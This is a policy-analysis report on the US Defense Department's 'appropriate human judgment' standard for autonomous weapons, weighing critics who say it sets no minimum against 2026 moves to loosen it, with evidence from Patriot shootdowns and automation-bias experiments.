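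The two sides are closer on accountability than they sound. The United States denies that autonomy lets anyone escape responsibility, since machines are not "intervening moral agents" and commanders answer for their decisions. The 2017 paper adds two qualifications. The law judges commanders on the information they had at the time, and a mere malfunction does not violate the law of war even if it kills civilians. Both are orthodox and apply equally to an ordinary bomb with a faulty fin. Together, though, they mean that a well-tested weapon launched in good faith could kill a busload of people without any individual having broken the law. Supporters of control want someone close enough to the strike to have prevented it, and the assurance that a human is always responsible does not give them that.

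### New rules and old weapons

Finally, the United States objects to the effect a new term would have on the law. It pointed out in 2018 that weapons treaties have never included a general standard for how people control weapons. The treaties aim at ends such as sparing civilians, and control is at most a means to those ends. The United States also argued that technology would soon overtake detailed standards, and that governments should instead exchange their practices and review each new weapon carefully.

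A second, underlying worry is that if a Geneva text required human control, lawyers might find that some weapons armies have used for decades lack it. The 2018 paper does not make this argument explicitly, but it presents HARM and the SMArt 155 as common weapons whose use hands no decision to a machine. A rule that required a person to choose each target would put the legality of both in doubt.

Campaigners answer the objection that the rule would be new by saying that the CCW exists to make new rules. Article 36's *Opening statement on autonomous weapons to CCW expert meeting, April 2016* (2016), from a British group that did much to popularise "meaningful human control", notes that states set up the convention partly because they doubted that national weapons reviews would be enough. The objection that a rule would become obsolete is stronger, but it applies to technical standards, such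 as a required screen layout or reaction time. A general rule that people must control the use of force would become outdated no sooner than a general rule that they must exercise judgment over it.

The American worry that a control rule would cover existing weapons is reasonable as long as nobody agrees which weapons the rule would apply to. But the American position on these weapons has been awkward. In 2016 Meier told the meeting that homing munitions and defensive systems such as Patriot and Aegis were not lethal autonomous weapons and were outside the scope of the talks. Two years later the United States cited Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx as autonomous weapons for which less human involvement might be more appropriate. If such systems are outside the talks, a control rule agreed there would not apply to them, so they are a weak reason to oppose one. The best defence of the American worry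 is Meier's complaint that other delegations' definitions were broad enough to include existing weapons.

A rule requiring human control could cover these weapons without prohibiting them. The ICRC (2026) counts systems that attack missiles, radars and warships as autonomous weapons already in use, and notes that armed forces generally use them where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. It is concerned that loosening these constraints, along with swarms and the use of AI in targeting, could lead to a loss of human control. On that understanding, limits on where a weapon operates and what it may hit are a form of control, so Phalanx would satisfy the rule.

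The United States has not changed its position. It reaffirmed its earlier papers in *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) and repeated in a 2024 submission that the law of war already supplies the framework.

### Whether the quarrel is only about words

Some participants have treated "judgment" and "control" as near-synonyms. Human Rights Watch told the 2018 meeting that states were using terms such as "control", "intervention" and "judgment" for one concept. The ICRC's statement leaves open whether control should be "meaningful", "appropriate" or "effective". Article 36 argued that human judgment implies at least some control, which seems right, since a judgment that had no effect on what the weapon did would not be a judgment over the use of force.

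In March 2026 the US delegation refused to accept "control" and offered "good faith human judgement and care" instead, which suggests that the United States does not see the terms as interchangeable. The choice matters in practice if one wording would allow a use of a weapon that the other would forbid. Whether it does depends on the version of control. The Harvard clinic and Human Rights Watch want control over individual attacks, "not simply overall operations", and think that only a ban on fully autonomous weapons can guarantee it. A looser version would accept strict limits on area, time and type of target as control. The table applies all three wordings to cases from earlier in this report. No court or treaty body has ruled on any of these cases, so the entries are interpretations.

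| Use | American standard | Control over each attack | Control through strict limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode against incoming missiles | Allowed | Forbidden if read literally | Allowed |
| Tank-hunting munitions over 25 square km for 20 minutes, with fresh images | Allowed | Forbidden | Probably allowed |
| The same munitions over 2,500 populated square km for 12 hours | Unclear; the duty of care probably forbids it | Forbidden | Forbidden |
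| An operator who approves a machine's targets by reflex | Allowed if the design left room for thought; the duty of care probably forbids it | Forbidden, if control must be informed | Forbidden, if control must be informed |

The second row is the clearest case of a real difference between judgment and control. A commander who has just seen film of the whole box has exercised judgment in the American sense, but no person selects the vehicles the munitions destroy. Those who demand control over each attack would forbid the mission even if it killed only enemy tank crews. They would object that a machine chose which of those people died, and more accurate sensors would not change that.

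The table shows no use that the Pentagon's rules as a whole clearly allow and that the strict limits in the looser version of control clearly forbid. The large box comes closest, but the result there depends on whether one counts only the standard or also the duty of care. There would be a clear difference if the looser version also required that someone be able to stop the weapon in flight, which the directive does not explicitly require. The US disagreement with moderate supporters of control is therefore mostly about wording, while its disagreement with the campaigners is entirely about substance.

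### The exception for nuclear weapons

The United States has accepted the word "control," which it resists elsewhere, for the decision to use nuclear weapons. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a public statement of nuclear policy, the Biden administration committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use them.

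The exception can be reconciled with the standard. The two presidents wanted the decision to be under human control, which is close to the Pentagon's reading of judgment over the use of force. Nobody can steer or recall a ballistic missile after launch. A flexible standard can also be strict when the stakes are high. Unlike a Phalanx crew, a president has a little time to decide, because a missile launched from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States. A mistaken launch would also do far more harm than a wasted burst from a ship's gun.

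Two of the American arguments are weakened, however. Washington has complained that "human control" is too subjective to be useful, yet it agreed on the term with its main military rival. It has also resisted fixed minimums, but the 2022 commitment is a fixed minimum for a whole category of weapon. That commitment even covers the information on which a president would act, which goes further than the directive does for conventional targeting. The arguments about accuracy and about whom the law binds are unaffected, since neither depends on "human control" being meaningless. The exception suggests that the United States can accept a control rule when the category is narrow, everyone knows which weapons belong to it, and the rule doesn't prevent its forces from doing anything they want to do. None of these conditions holds for autonomous weapons in general.

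It is less certain whether the exception still stands in 2026. A posture review states the policy of the administration that issues it, and the Lima affirmation was a political statement that does not bind a successor. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which became law in December 2024, made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. That policy remains in force under a new president unless Congress amends it, but it refers to human action, not control. It is unclear whether the Trump administration, whose delegation rejected "human control" for other weapons in March 2026, would repeat the Lima wording.

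## The critics' case that the phrase sets no minimum

Many critics of the directive complain that "appropriate" sets no lower limit, that the text requires only that a weapon *allow* human judgment, and that the Pentagon decides whether its own weapons comply. They would accept the word "judgment", which American diplomats have defended for years over "control", if the Pentagon said how much judgment a weapon must allow.

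### What "appropriate" rules out

Critics have objected to the word "appropriate" since the directive was issued. In November 2012, Charli Carpenter wrote in *Parsing the DoD's Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, that the phrase "leaves a lot open to interpretation". She thought this was especially true while people disagreed about whether humans are worse than machines at deciding when to fire. An official who believed humans are worse could conclude that the appropriate level of human judgment is close to none.

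In a 2023 review with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, Human Rights Watch found that neither version of the directive makes clear what an "appropriate level" is or who will determine it. Human Rights Watch accepts that human judgment is essential for complying with the law of war, but objects that the directive does not say how much is required.

Suppose a company offers the Army two versions of a munition that hunts armoured vehicles. One sends a picture of each vehicle to an operator, who has ten seconds to call off the attack. The other has no radio link and costs less. A commander decides where and when to launch either version. The standard applies to both, but its wording does not help the programme office decide whether the cheaper one allows enough human judgment. The wording does seem to exclude a munition that launches itself without any human decision, but few armies would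 want one.

The vagueness matters more if the directive's other categories are also unclear. In *A human touch*, a chapter on how to interpret the phrase, Saxon (2016) called American policy "somewhat vague" and argued that the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons was becoming "a distinction without a difference". His example was a new American anti-ship missile that the United States called semi-autonomous, although it could fly hundreds of miles after release and then identify and destroy a target without human oversight. The 2023 glossary partly resolves this objection, because a missile sent after a particular group of ships now clearly counts as semi-autonomous. But the glossary sets no limit on how old the operator's information about those ships can be.

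The Pentagon's objection that a fixed minimum would be too strict for missile defence and too lax for a weapon that hunts people applies only to a single minimum for every weapon. Human Rights Watch wants different rules for different weapons. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people, ban those that by their nature lack meaningful human control, and regulate the rest. It also concedes that the directive's exemption from senior review for local defence against sudden or massed attacks "may be legitimate". That exemption covers only weapons aimed at objects, so the Pentagon already separates weapons that target people from weapons that target objects when deciding which need review. It could set minimum levels of judgment along the same line.

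Human Rights Watch's proposal also does not specify how much control is enough. The review says that control includes both the mental judgment and the physical act needed to prevent harm. The ban on targeting people is much more definite.

Defenders also argue that other rules supply the limit. A commentary in War on the Rocks points out that the directive contains explicit criteria that developers should already be meeting. But these criteria more often name what developers must address than how much is required. The US Department of Defense's summary of requirements for the 2023 version calls for "appropriate" levels of judgment, "appropriate" care, and "appropriate" performance under realistic conditions. Because the testing clauses use the same word, they do not show how much judgment is enough.

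The law of war comes closer to setting a minimum. Proportionality requires commanders to estimate the harm to civilians, so they need enough information to do that. But the law would require this even if the directive did not exist. The best case that the phrase adds something is that it affects the engineers and buyers who decide, years before an attack, what a commander will be able to do, while the law binds the people who carry out the attack. That is a strong reason to have a design rule, and also a reason for the rule to specify how much room for human judgment a design must leave.

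Some people who share the Pentagon's reading of judgment also want a definition. In a monograph for the US Army War College, Deveraux (2026) urges the department to define clearly what appropriate human judgment means throughout the engagement process, rather than fixate on what an operator can do after activating a weapon. Such a definition could include planning decisions, as the Pentagon wishes, and still specify for programme offices what those decisions must cover.

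Human Rights Watch also objects to smaller changes of wording in the 2023 text, including the new definition of an unintended engagement. The 2012 definition covered force "resulting in damage" to people or objects that operators did not intend to target, and the new one covers force "against" them. On Human Rights Watch's reading, a weapon that hit the right target but also wrecked a water main beside it might no longer count as having failed. This worry seems mostly misplaced, because the 2023 definition also includes unacceptable levels of collateral damage.

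The new version also drops several uses of the word "control". One was in the 2012 clause on testing, which aimed to prevent failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". That phrase was about outsiders taking over a weapon, so deleting it does not reduce what commanders must decide. An unnamed Pentagon official told civil society groups at a briefing that "control" had raised questions about how it differed from "judgment", and that it was "cleaner" to remove it. The department could have answered those questions by defining both terms.

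### "Designed to allow"

Because the standard is a rule about design, a weapon can meet it on the day the Army accepts it, whatever its crews do afterwards. Human Rights Watch objected to the change from "shall" to "will" in the standard because "shall" indicates a legal obligation. The Pentagon official said the change only followed the department's style guide, which does tell writers not to use "shall". The word "allow", which appears in both versions, is more important.

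For example, engineers might design an air-defence console that gives the operator a minute to consider each approaching object. If thirty objects arrive in the same minute, the operator has two seconds for each. The console is still the one the reviewers approved, but the operator has no time to think about what to shoot.

Saxon argued that the increasing speed of autonomous technology, together with pressure to pursue military necessity and advantage, would eventually make the standard "ineffective and irrelevant". Later events support his premise about speed. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes reports that US Central Command used a system called Maven in the war against Iran to bring information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Maven supports decisions and does not fire weapons, so it is probably outside the directive, but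 a commander who gets targets that quickly will also want weapons that can act just as quickly.

Mako and Al-Thani similarly used Israel's Lavender program to argue that human judgment can shrink to a formality. But Kahn and colleagues, citing a *Washington Post* investigation, believe that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were probably wrong. In their view, the strikes reflected the confidence level Israeli commanders had chosen to accept for a target. If so, the important judgment was the commanders' choice of that level. The Pentagon's reading of the phrase would count that choice as human judgment, even if it was a bad one.

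The main reply to the complaint about "allow" is that the directive covers use as well as design. Its duty of care applies to the people who use a weapon, and its training clauses are supposed to prepare them. The Pentagon also counts it as judgment when a commander switches an air-defence system to automatic because thirty missiles are coming. This reply is correct about the text, but it does not settle whether people who have room to judge actually use it.

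### The Pentagon as its own judge

Human Rights Watch also asks who determines what is appropriate. For now it is always someone in the Pentagon, because the programme offices, test organisations and senior reviewers all belong to the department. Human Rights Watch recommends open reviews and a national law. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls on Congress to set a "statutory floor" on human involvement in lethal force. It argues that the most urgent issue is no longer autonomy itself but the spread of modern AI into a wider range of operations than older autonomous weapons covered. If that is right, officials cannot rely on their long experience with systems such as Phalanx to judge what is appropriate for the newer weapons.

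Defenders can fairly answer that every government that reviews the legality of new weapons reviews its own, and that outsiders rarely have access to the classified test results. But self-assessment is safest when someone else could check the result. A later test can show that an office overstated the range of its missile, but nobody can show that the office was wrong to certify that the missile leaves people an "appropriate" role, because the office also decided what the word means. A published minimum would largely solve this problem, even if the Pentagon remained its own judge. Putting the current phrase into law would make it harder to change, but no clearer.

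### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Air defence crews have worked with automated identification for decades, so their experience is a good source of evidence on whether people use the room for judgment that a design gives them. One of the most useful accounts is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises an official inquiry into the loss of a British jet.

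In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, the Tornado was returning from a mission over Iraq to its base in Kuwait. A US Army Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the aircraft began to descend, at about 18,000 feet, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery crew's screen showed the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide. They fired a missile that killed the pilot and the navigator instantly.

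The inquiry found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement for self-defence. It named eight contributory factors, and most of them arose long before that minute began. The computer's criteria were based on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of the threat from Iraq, so they were very broad. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew therefore relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. One set of identification codes, which all coalition aircraft used, was missing from their system. The Tornado's own identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. (The inquiry also lists "autonomous" operation as a factor, but this means that the battery was working apart from its headquarters.)

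The crew's training made things worse. The inquiry found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and "trust the Patriot system". Their training focused on recognising generic threats and included little about false alarms. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

A human decided to fire, and had a minute to do so, far longer than a Phalanx crew may get. A weapon that left its crew that much time would probably satisfy the standard today. But this crew lacked information that might have contradicted the screen, and training that taught them to doubt it. The current directive addresses those gaps in its clauses on training and realistic testing, not in its sentence about human judgment.

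The case cannot show that the newer clauses would have saved the Tornado, because the directive came nine years later. It also does not prove that the crew simply deferred to the machine. Even a sceptical crew might have fired with that symbol on the screen, no answer to their query and no direct link to headquarters.

On 2 April, two Patriot missiles hit an F/A-18C that Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy was flying back to the carrier USS *Kitty Hawk*. He died instantly, according to The Register (2004). In a third incident, a US Air Force F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar after finding the aircraft targeted (FlightGlobal, 2004). In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) attribute the two fatal accidents to a cascade of human and machine failures, citing among the causes an organisational practice that "defaulted towards the automated settings".

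The Army chose that practice, so the cases are hard to use as evidence about individual crews. Kahn and colleagues attribute errors to the organisation, not the operator's psychology, when its standing procedures instruct soldiers to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. A rule that gives operators more time will not help much if they are trained not to use it.

Crews can also make the opposite mistake. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. More human judgment at the moment of firing would not have saved the passengers.

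### Experiments on deference to machines

Experiments can separate what a person would have decided alone from what they decided after a machine advised them, which accident inquiries cannot easily do. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is the rejection of good advice because it comes from a machine.

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 from each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to say whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country or an enemy. They learned the identifying features and did five practice rounds with feedback. In the ten test rounds that followed, they had seven or ten seconds to answer, and some features were partly or fully hidden. After each answer, most received a recommendation from a source that the survey described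 as an AI or a human analyst, and as thoroughly tested or still in testing. The recommendation was right or wrong at random, and participants could then change their answer.

They did so in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they got advice. After allowing for other differences, the chance of switching to follow the AI was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a modest amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Participants who had got every practice round right changed their answer after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who had got every one wrong.

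These results suggest that a little familiarity with AI can make people more willing to defer to it, which should concern any military that gives its operators brief training on a new system. But the differences are fairly small, and the figures include every change of answer, even from wrong to right, so the rise from 20 to 25 per cent does not by itself show more bias or more mistakes.

Horowitz and Kahn argued that the general public was a reasonable stand-in for the relatively junior personnel who do such tasks. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, out of 529 whom the course director had invited. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25.

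The cadets followed wrong AI advice less often than the public did. Kahn and colleagues examined the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the recommendation against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds (20 of 516), and the public did so in 9.0 per cent (143 of 1,592). Those percentages understate deference because they include rounds in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

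The cadets also changed their answers more often when told that their adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 per cent of rounds) than when told that it was still in testing (4.6 per cent). The comparison group barely distinguished between the two. The directive's training clauses depend on operators making this distinction.

The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds, about the same as the public's 45.1 per cent, and concludes that training may reduce excessive trust without reducing excessive distrust. This finding is harder to interpret, because the comparison seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. The 236 cadets played 1,180 easier rounds, and about 44 per cent of all rounds came with AI advice, so roughly 520 of the easier rounds would have had it. The comparison contains 516 rounds, which is nearly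 all of that estimate. If it does include rounds in which the advice and first answer agreed, a cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice, and the real rate of rejection is much lower than 44 per cent.

The comparison has other limits. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets three years later, when AI tools were more familiar. The cadets were also better at the task, scoring 77 per cent in practice against the public's 52 per cent. The statistical model allows for that difference, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove that training caused the better results. Horowitz had also worked on the 2023 directive, and Samotin works at West Point, although the team published the method and its limits in detail.

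A twelve-minute survey also differs from a long watch beside a system that is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people wrongly deferred to automation more often when it was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. This is a problem for the Pentagon's claim that testing supplies the limit, because operators may stop checking a weapon that does well in testing.

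The experiments are most relevant to weapons and software that propose a target for a person to approve. They provide very little evidence about autonomous weapons, which do not need that approval. For autonomous weapons, the Pentagon relies on a commander's estimate, before launch, of what the weapon will do over the following minutes or hours. An experiment on that kind of judgment would have to give commanders a map, an error rate and a mission, then measure how large an area they chose and whether they changed it when the error rate rose. Neither study did anything similar.

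### A platoon leader's mistake

People can also misjudge a target without any machine to defer to. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), an essay published by West Point's Modern War Institute on 2 October, describes a firefight in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, in August 2009. Ramos's Ranger platoon had been fighting for twenty hours. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in, his snipers reported enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, and one nearly lost his eyesight. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

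He thinks that AI might have helped by combining the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions, but he still wants a person to decide whether to kill in close ground combat. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and he argues that a computer compares patterns without understanding any of this. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean or in structured airspace, where the surroundings are simpler.

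The essay's evidence is one man's memory of one mistake, which cannot show that a machine would have done worse. A human error is also an odd basis for arguing that humans should decide. His claim that AI's limits in ground combat are structural, and that more data and computing power will not remove them, is a prediction that many engineers would dispute. The essay is stronger on responsibility, because everyone involved knew at once who had made the decision. The Pentagon would say that responsibility is just as clear when a commander launches an autonomous munition, but that commander might not know which target the munition had selected until after the strike.

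Ramos would set a minimum that depends on where the fighting happens, and he would require a human decision for lethal force in close ground combat. The directive sets no such minimum. The Pentagon could approve an autonomous weapon for the kind of street he describes if its senior reviewers concluded that the design left commanders an appropriate role.

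## The case for loosening the standard

Other critics think the directive already demands too much and delays weapons that American forces need. President Trump adopted part of their argument in his memorandum of 5 June 2026 (NSPM-11), which ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a yearly review.

The deadline fell on 3 September. By early December 2026 the Pentagon had not published an update, and no official appears to have publicly explained the delay. The 2023 text remains the published policy, though officials may have finished a new version without releasing it.

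### What the president ordered

Trump's order leaves the Pentagon a lot of room. He asked for an update that would ensure "the deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command" and be consistent with four policies in the same White House memorandum. One policy is to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Another is to ensure that military AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and to test it rigorously. Officials could therefore cite the memorandum to support either less testing or more.

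Some of its definitions are demanding. It defines a robust system as one that maintains its performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". If the update adopted that definition, a tank-hunting munition built for the desert would also have to work over a city. The 2023 directive instead expects commanders to use a weapon only in ways consistent with its testing.

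The yearly review may matter more than the deadline, since the Pentagon took ten years to replace the 2012 version. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) gives keeping pace with AI as the reason, and Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be outdated within six months. But a weapon can take years to develop, so if the Pentagon revised the directive often, a manufacturer could pass the senior review before development under one set of rules and face another before fielding.

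Commentators disagree about how much difference the order will make. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) warned that it could "herald a major change" in policy on autonomous warfare. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion piece from the week of the deadline, stressed that Trump had asked for both faster adoption of AI and a preserved chain of command. Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 update, told NOTUS that he was not very worried, because he trusts the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys.

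### From a supposed ban to a race

The complaint that the directive holds weapons back began when some officers mistook the 2012 version for a ban, a confusion Allen described in his 2022 commentary for CSIS. He thought the policy itself was sound because it allowed new kinds of autonomous weapon but set a high procedural and technical bar for them.

The 2023 reissue was partly meant to correct the misreading. Horowitz said that the department wanted "a common understanding both inside and outside the Pentagon", according to Breaking Defense, and he told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, thought the new version seemed designed to ease autonomous weapons into the arsenal. If confusion was the obstacle, clearer language was the right remedy and the standard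 did not have to change.

By 2026 the argument for loosening the standard was more about how wars are fought than how officers read the directive. Its supporters point to the speed of combat, the loss of radio links and the weapons of rival states.

The most official version of the argument from speed is in the joint targeting doctrine, the Pentagon's guide to choosing what to attack, which it revised in April. Bloomberg reviewed the unreleased document and found a new chapter on the future of targeting. The chapter foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and contrasts them with current practice, in which a person starts the action. It predicts that AI will shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it.

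Such systems would be operator-supervised weapons, like Phalanx, if the person watching could stop them. The directive has allowed these weapons since 2012, so this part of the doctrine needs no change to the standard. But it would extend their use from last-second defence to targeting in general, including attacks that don't have to happen within seconds.

The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI without human oversight. It says that AI-enhanced decisions require "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but supplies none. The overdue directive would be an obvious place for them. A Joint Staff spokesperson told Bloomberg that the revisions came from a multi-year process that drew on exercises and wargames, so the doctrine is probably not just a reaction to the war in Iran.

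That war does show the risks of speed. In February 2026 an American strike killed more than 100 people at a girls' school that US forces had mistaken for a military target. The planning had involved an AI targeting system, according to the Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon's Emil Michael Says*, and NOTUS wrote that outdated data was reportedly to blame. The Pentagon has not released its findings. At a Washington hearing in September, critics warned that AI may produce targets faster than people can authenticate them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that more automation could also help, for example by comparing a proposed target with public maps and flagging anything odd for a person to check. A faster system can include that check, but only if its designers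 build it in and commanders leave time to act on it.

Most military drones need a continuous radio link to an operator, and jamming, hills or distance can break it. Many drones then fall out of the sky or drift off course, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 CSIS paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande. They write that a strike with one small piloted drone in Ukraine typically takes three to six people. At that rate, a hundred simultaneous strikes would take 300 to 600 people. Drones that could find and attack targets by themselves would need neither the link nor most of the crew.

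The directive already permits part of this. Tan describes Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia. Operators chose the final targets on their screens, and the drones' software could adjust their flight after they lost the signal. Because a person selected the targets, an American version would probably count as semi-autonomous and would not need the senior review.

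If jamming cuts a drone's link before anyone has chosen a target, and the drone then finds one itself, it is an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon can still build it, usually after the senior review. Jamming is therefore a good reason to approve some autonomous weapons, and perhaps to approve them sooner. It does little to justify changing the standard, because the Pentagon interprets the standard as allowing a commander to exercise judgment before launch, while the link still works.

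The argument about rivals relies heavily on one Russian weapon, the V2U. Tan reports that Russia deployed it in February 2025 and that, according to Ukrainian intelligence, it can select and attack targets without an operator. Bondar and Mande warn that Russia is learning from every engagement and that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". But they are inconsistent about what Russia has achieved, writing in one passage that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, though Russia has come closest, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. If Russia has only come close, the United States has more time than their conclusion implies.

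Even if the V2U does everything Ukrainian intelligence claims, its existence does not show that the directive is the reason the United States lacks an equivalent. Showing that would require evidence that the directive delayed American weapons.

### Whether the directive causes the delay

Such evidence is scarce, partly because the Pentagon keeps it private. In September 2023 a spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The department was still "largely unforthcoming" in June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. Outsiders cannot tell how many weapons the review has held up or for how long.

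People who complain about slowness often blame something other than the standard. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told a conference in the autumn of 2026 that Ukraine's drone war had caught the United States "flat-footed" because "we just didn't imagine it". He also said the country made about 1,000 drones under the previous administration and now has about 500,000. If those figures are right, the 2023 directive did not prevent a huge increase, although most of the new drones are probably not autonomous weapons. Bondar and Mande mainly blame grand programmes that take years to reach units, and armed services that each build their own software.

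The directive also cannot explain some delays, because it does not cover laboratory work or field experiments. Breaking Defense noted in 2023 that even the most advanced autonomous weapons programmes were still experimental.

The Pentagon's own list of obstacles to counter-drone weapons supports the same conclusion. In autumn 2026 it issued a memorandum to speed up their approval, summarised in a press release that The St Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. The memorandum lists authorities to operate, radio spectrum, weapons safety reviews and legal reviews as barriers, but not the directive's senior review. This is weak evidence about other weapons, however, because the directive already exempts much local defence against drones from that review.

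Critics of the directive can also argue that a programme office that expects a long review may never propose a weapon, and that such a case would leave no record. The claim that the directive slows American weapons development is plausible, but nobody has publicly demonstrated it.

### Whether the January memorandum removed the duty

The Department of War (2026) memorandum on AI strategy, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January, makes the broadest official case for speed. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In other words, he would rather field AI that does not always do what its users intend than field it late. A weapon that fails in this way can strike the wrong people.

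About two months later, Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* claimed that the memorandum "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate levels of human judgment. The memorandum's text does not support this. It mentions neither the directive nor human judgment, and it does not cancel or amend any existing directive. Later statements also suggest that the requirement remained in force. In June a Pentagon official cited the directive to NOTUS as current policy, and Michael said in the autumn that "we have to have appropriate human judgment at every level", as the Hindustan Times reported.

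Human Rights Watch had better grounds for a narrower worry, that the directive's requirements could be waived. Hegseth ordered a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to "waive non-statutory requirements". The directive is not a statute, and the barriers Hegseth wanted removed include testing, certification and any other policies that hold up rapid fielding. Read literally, the Department of War memorandum would let the board excuse a weapon from the directive's tests, or even from the standard. The under secretary for research and engineering, who sets up the board, is also responsible under the directive for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. There is no public sign that the board has waived any part of the directive.

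Hegseth also told the Pentagon's chief AI officer to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the memorandum. This could affect the standard, but it is unclear whether that guidance includes the directive, which also covers weapons that do not use AI. The memorandum's classified annex could affect the standard too, but its contents are not public. The January memorandum left the duty in place but gave officials new ways to avoid the requirements that support it.

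### Faster reviews, new definitions or a weaker duty

Loosening the directive could mean having the Pentagon review weapons faster, change which weapons fall into which class, or require less human judgment. An official could support any one of these and oppose the others.

The counter-drone memorandum shows what faster reviews might look like. Officials must treat delay as an operational risk and reuse earlier approvals and test data where relevant. They can grant interim approvals when tests show low or manageable risk. Legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days once the lawyers have the necessary information. Officials must give a written reason for turning down a request, but the release mentions no such requirement for approvals, which would tilt decisions towards approval. By 10 November Hegseth had issued a corrected copy of his counter-drone guidance. *Hegseth issues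 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes it as aimed at "historically lengthy approval processes".

Taking a similar approach to the senior review would not change the standard's wording. Deadlines and shared paperwork could save months with little downside. But commanders who launch autonomous munitions depend on test results to predict what the munitions will do, so they would have less to base their judgment on if the Pentagon saved time by testing less.

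The pressure for speed is likely to grow. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command and complained that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*). The Pentagon wants the command to have an initial capability by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

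New definitions could loosen or tighten the directive. Tan wants the Pentagon to clarify what counts as a "specific target group". In his example, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. Without a clearer definition, it is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for the individual tanks. At 30 km/h a tank could have moved 10 km, so the hunt might cover about 300 square km.

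If a commander's selection of a tank formation still counts after the formation breaks up, the swarm is semi-autonomous and avoids the senior review. Otherwise, it is an autonomous weapon and usually needs the review. The Pentagon could exempt a large group of weapons from the review by adopting the first reading, without changing the standard's text. Tan wants a tighter definition, partly because it is unclear whether a commander would be responsible for unlawful strikes on tanks that had left the formation.

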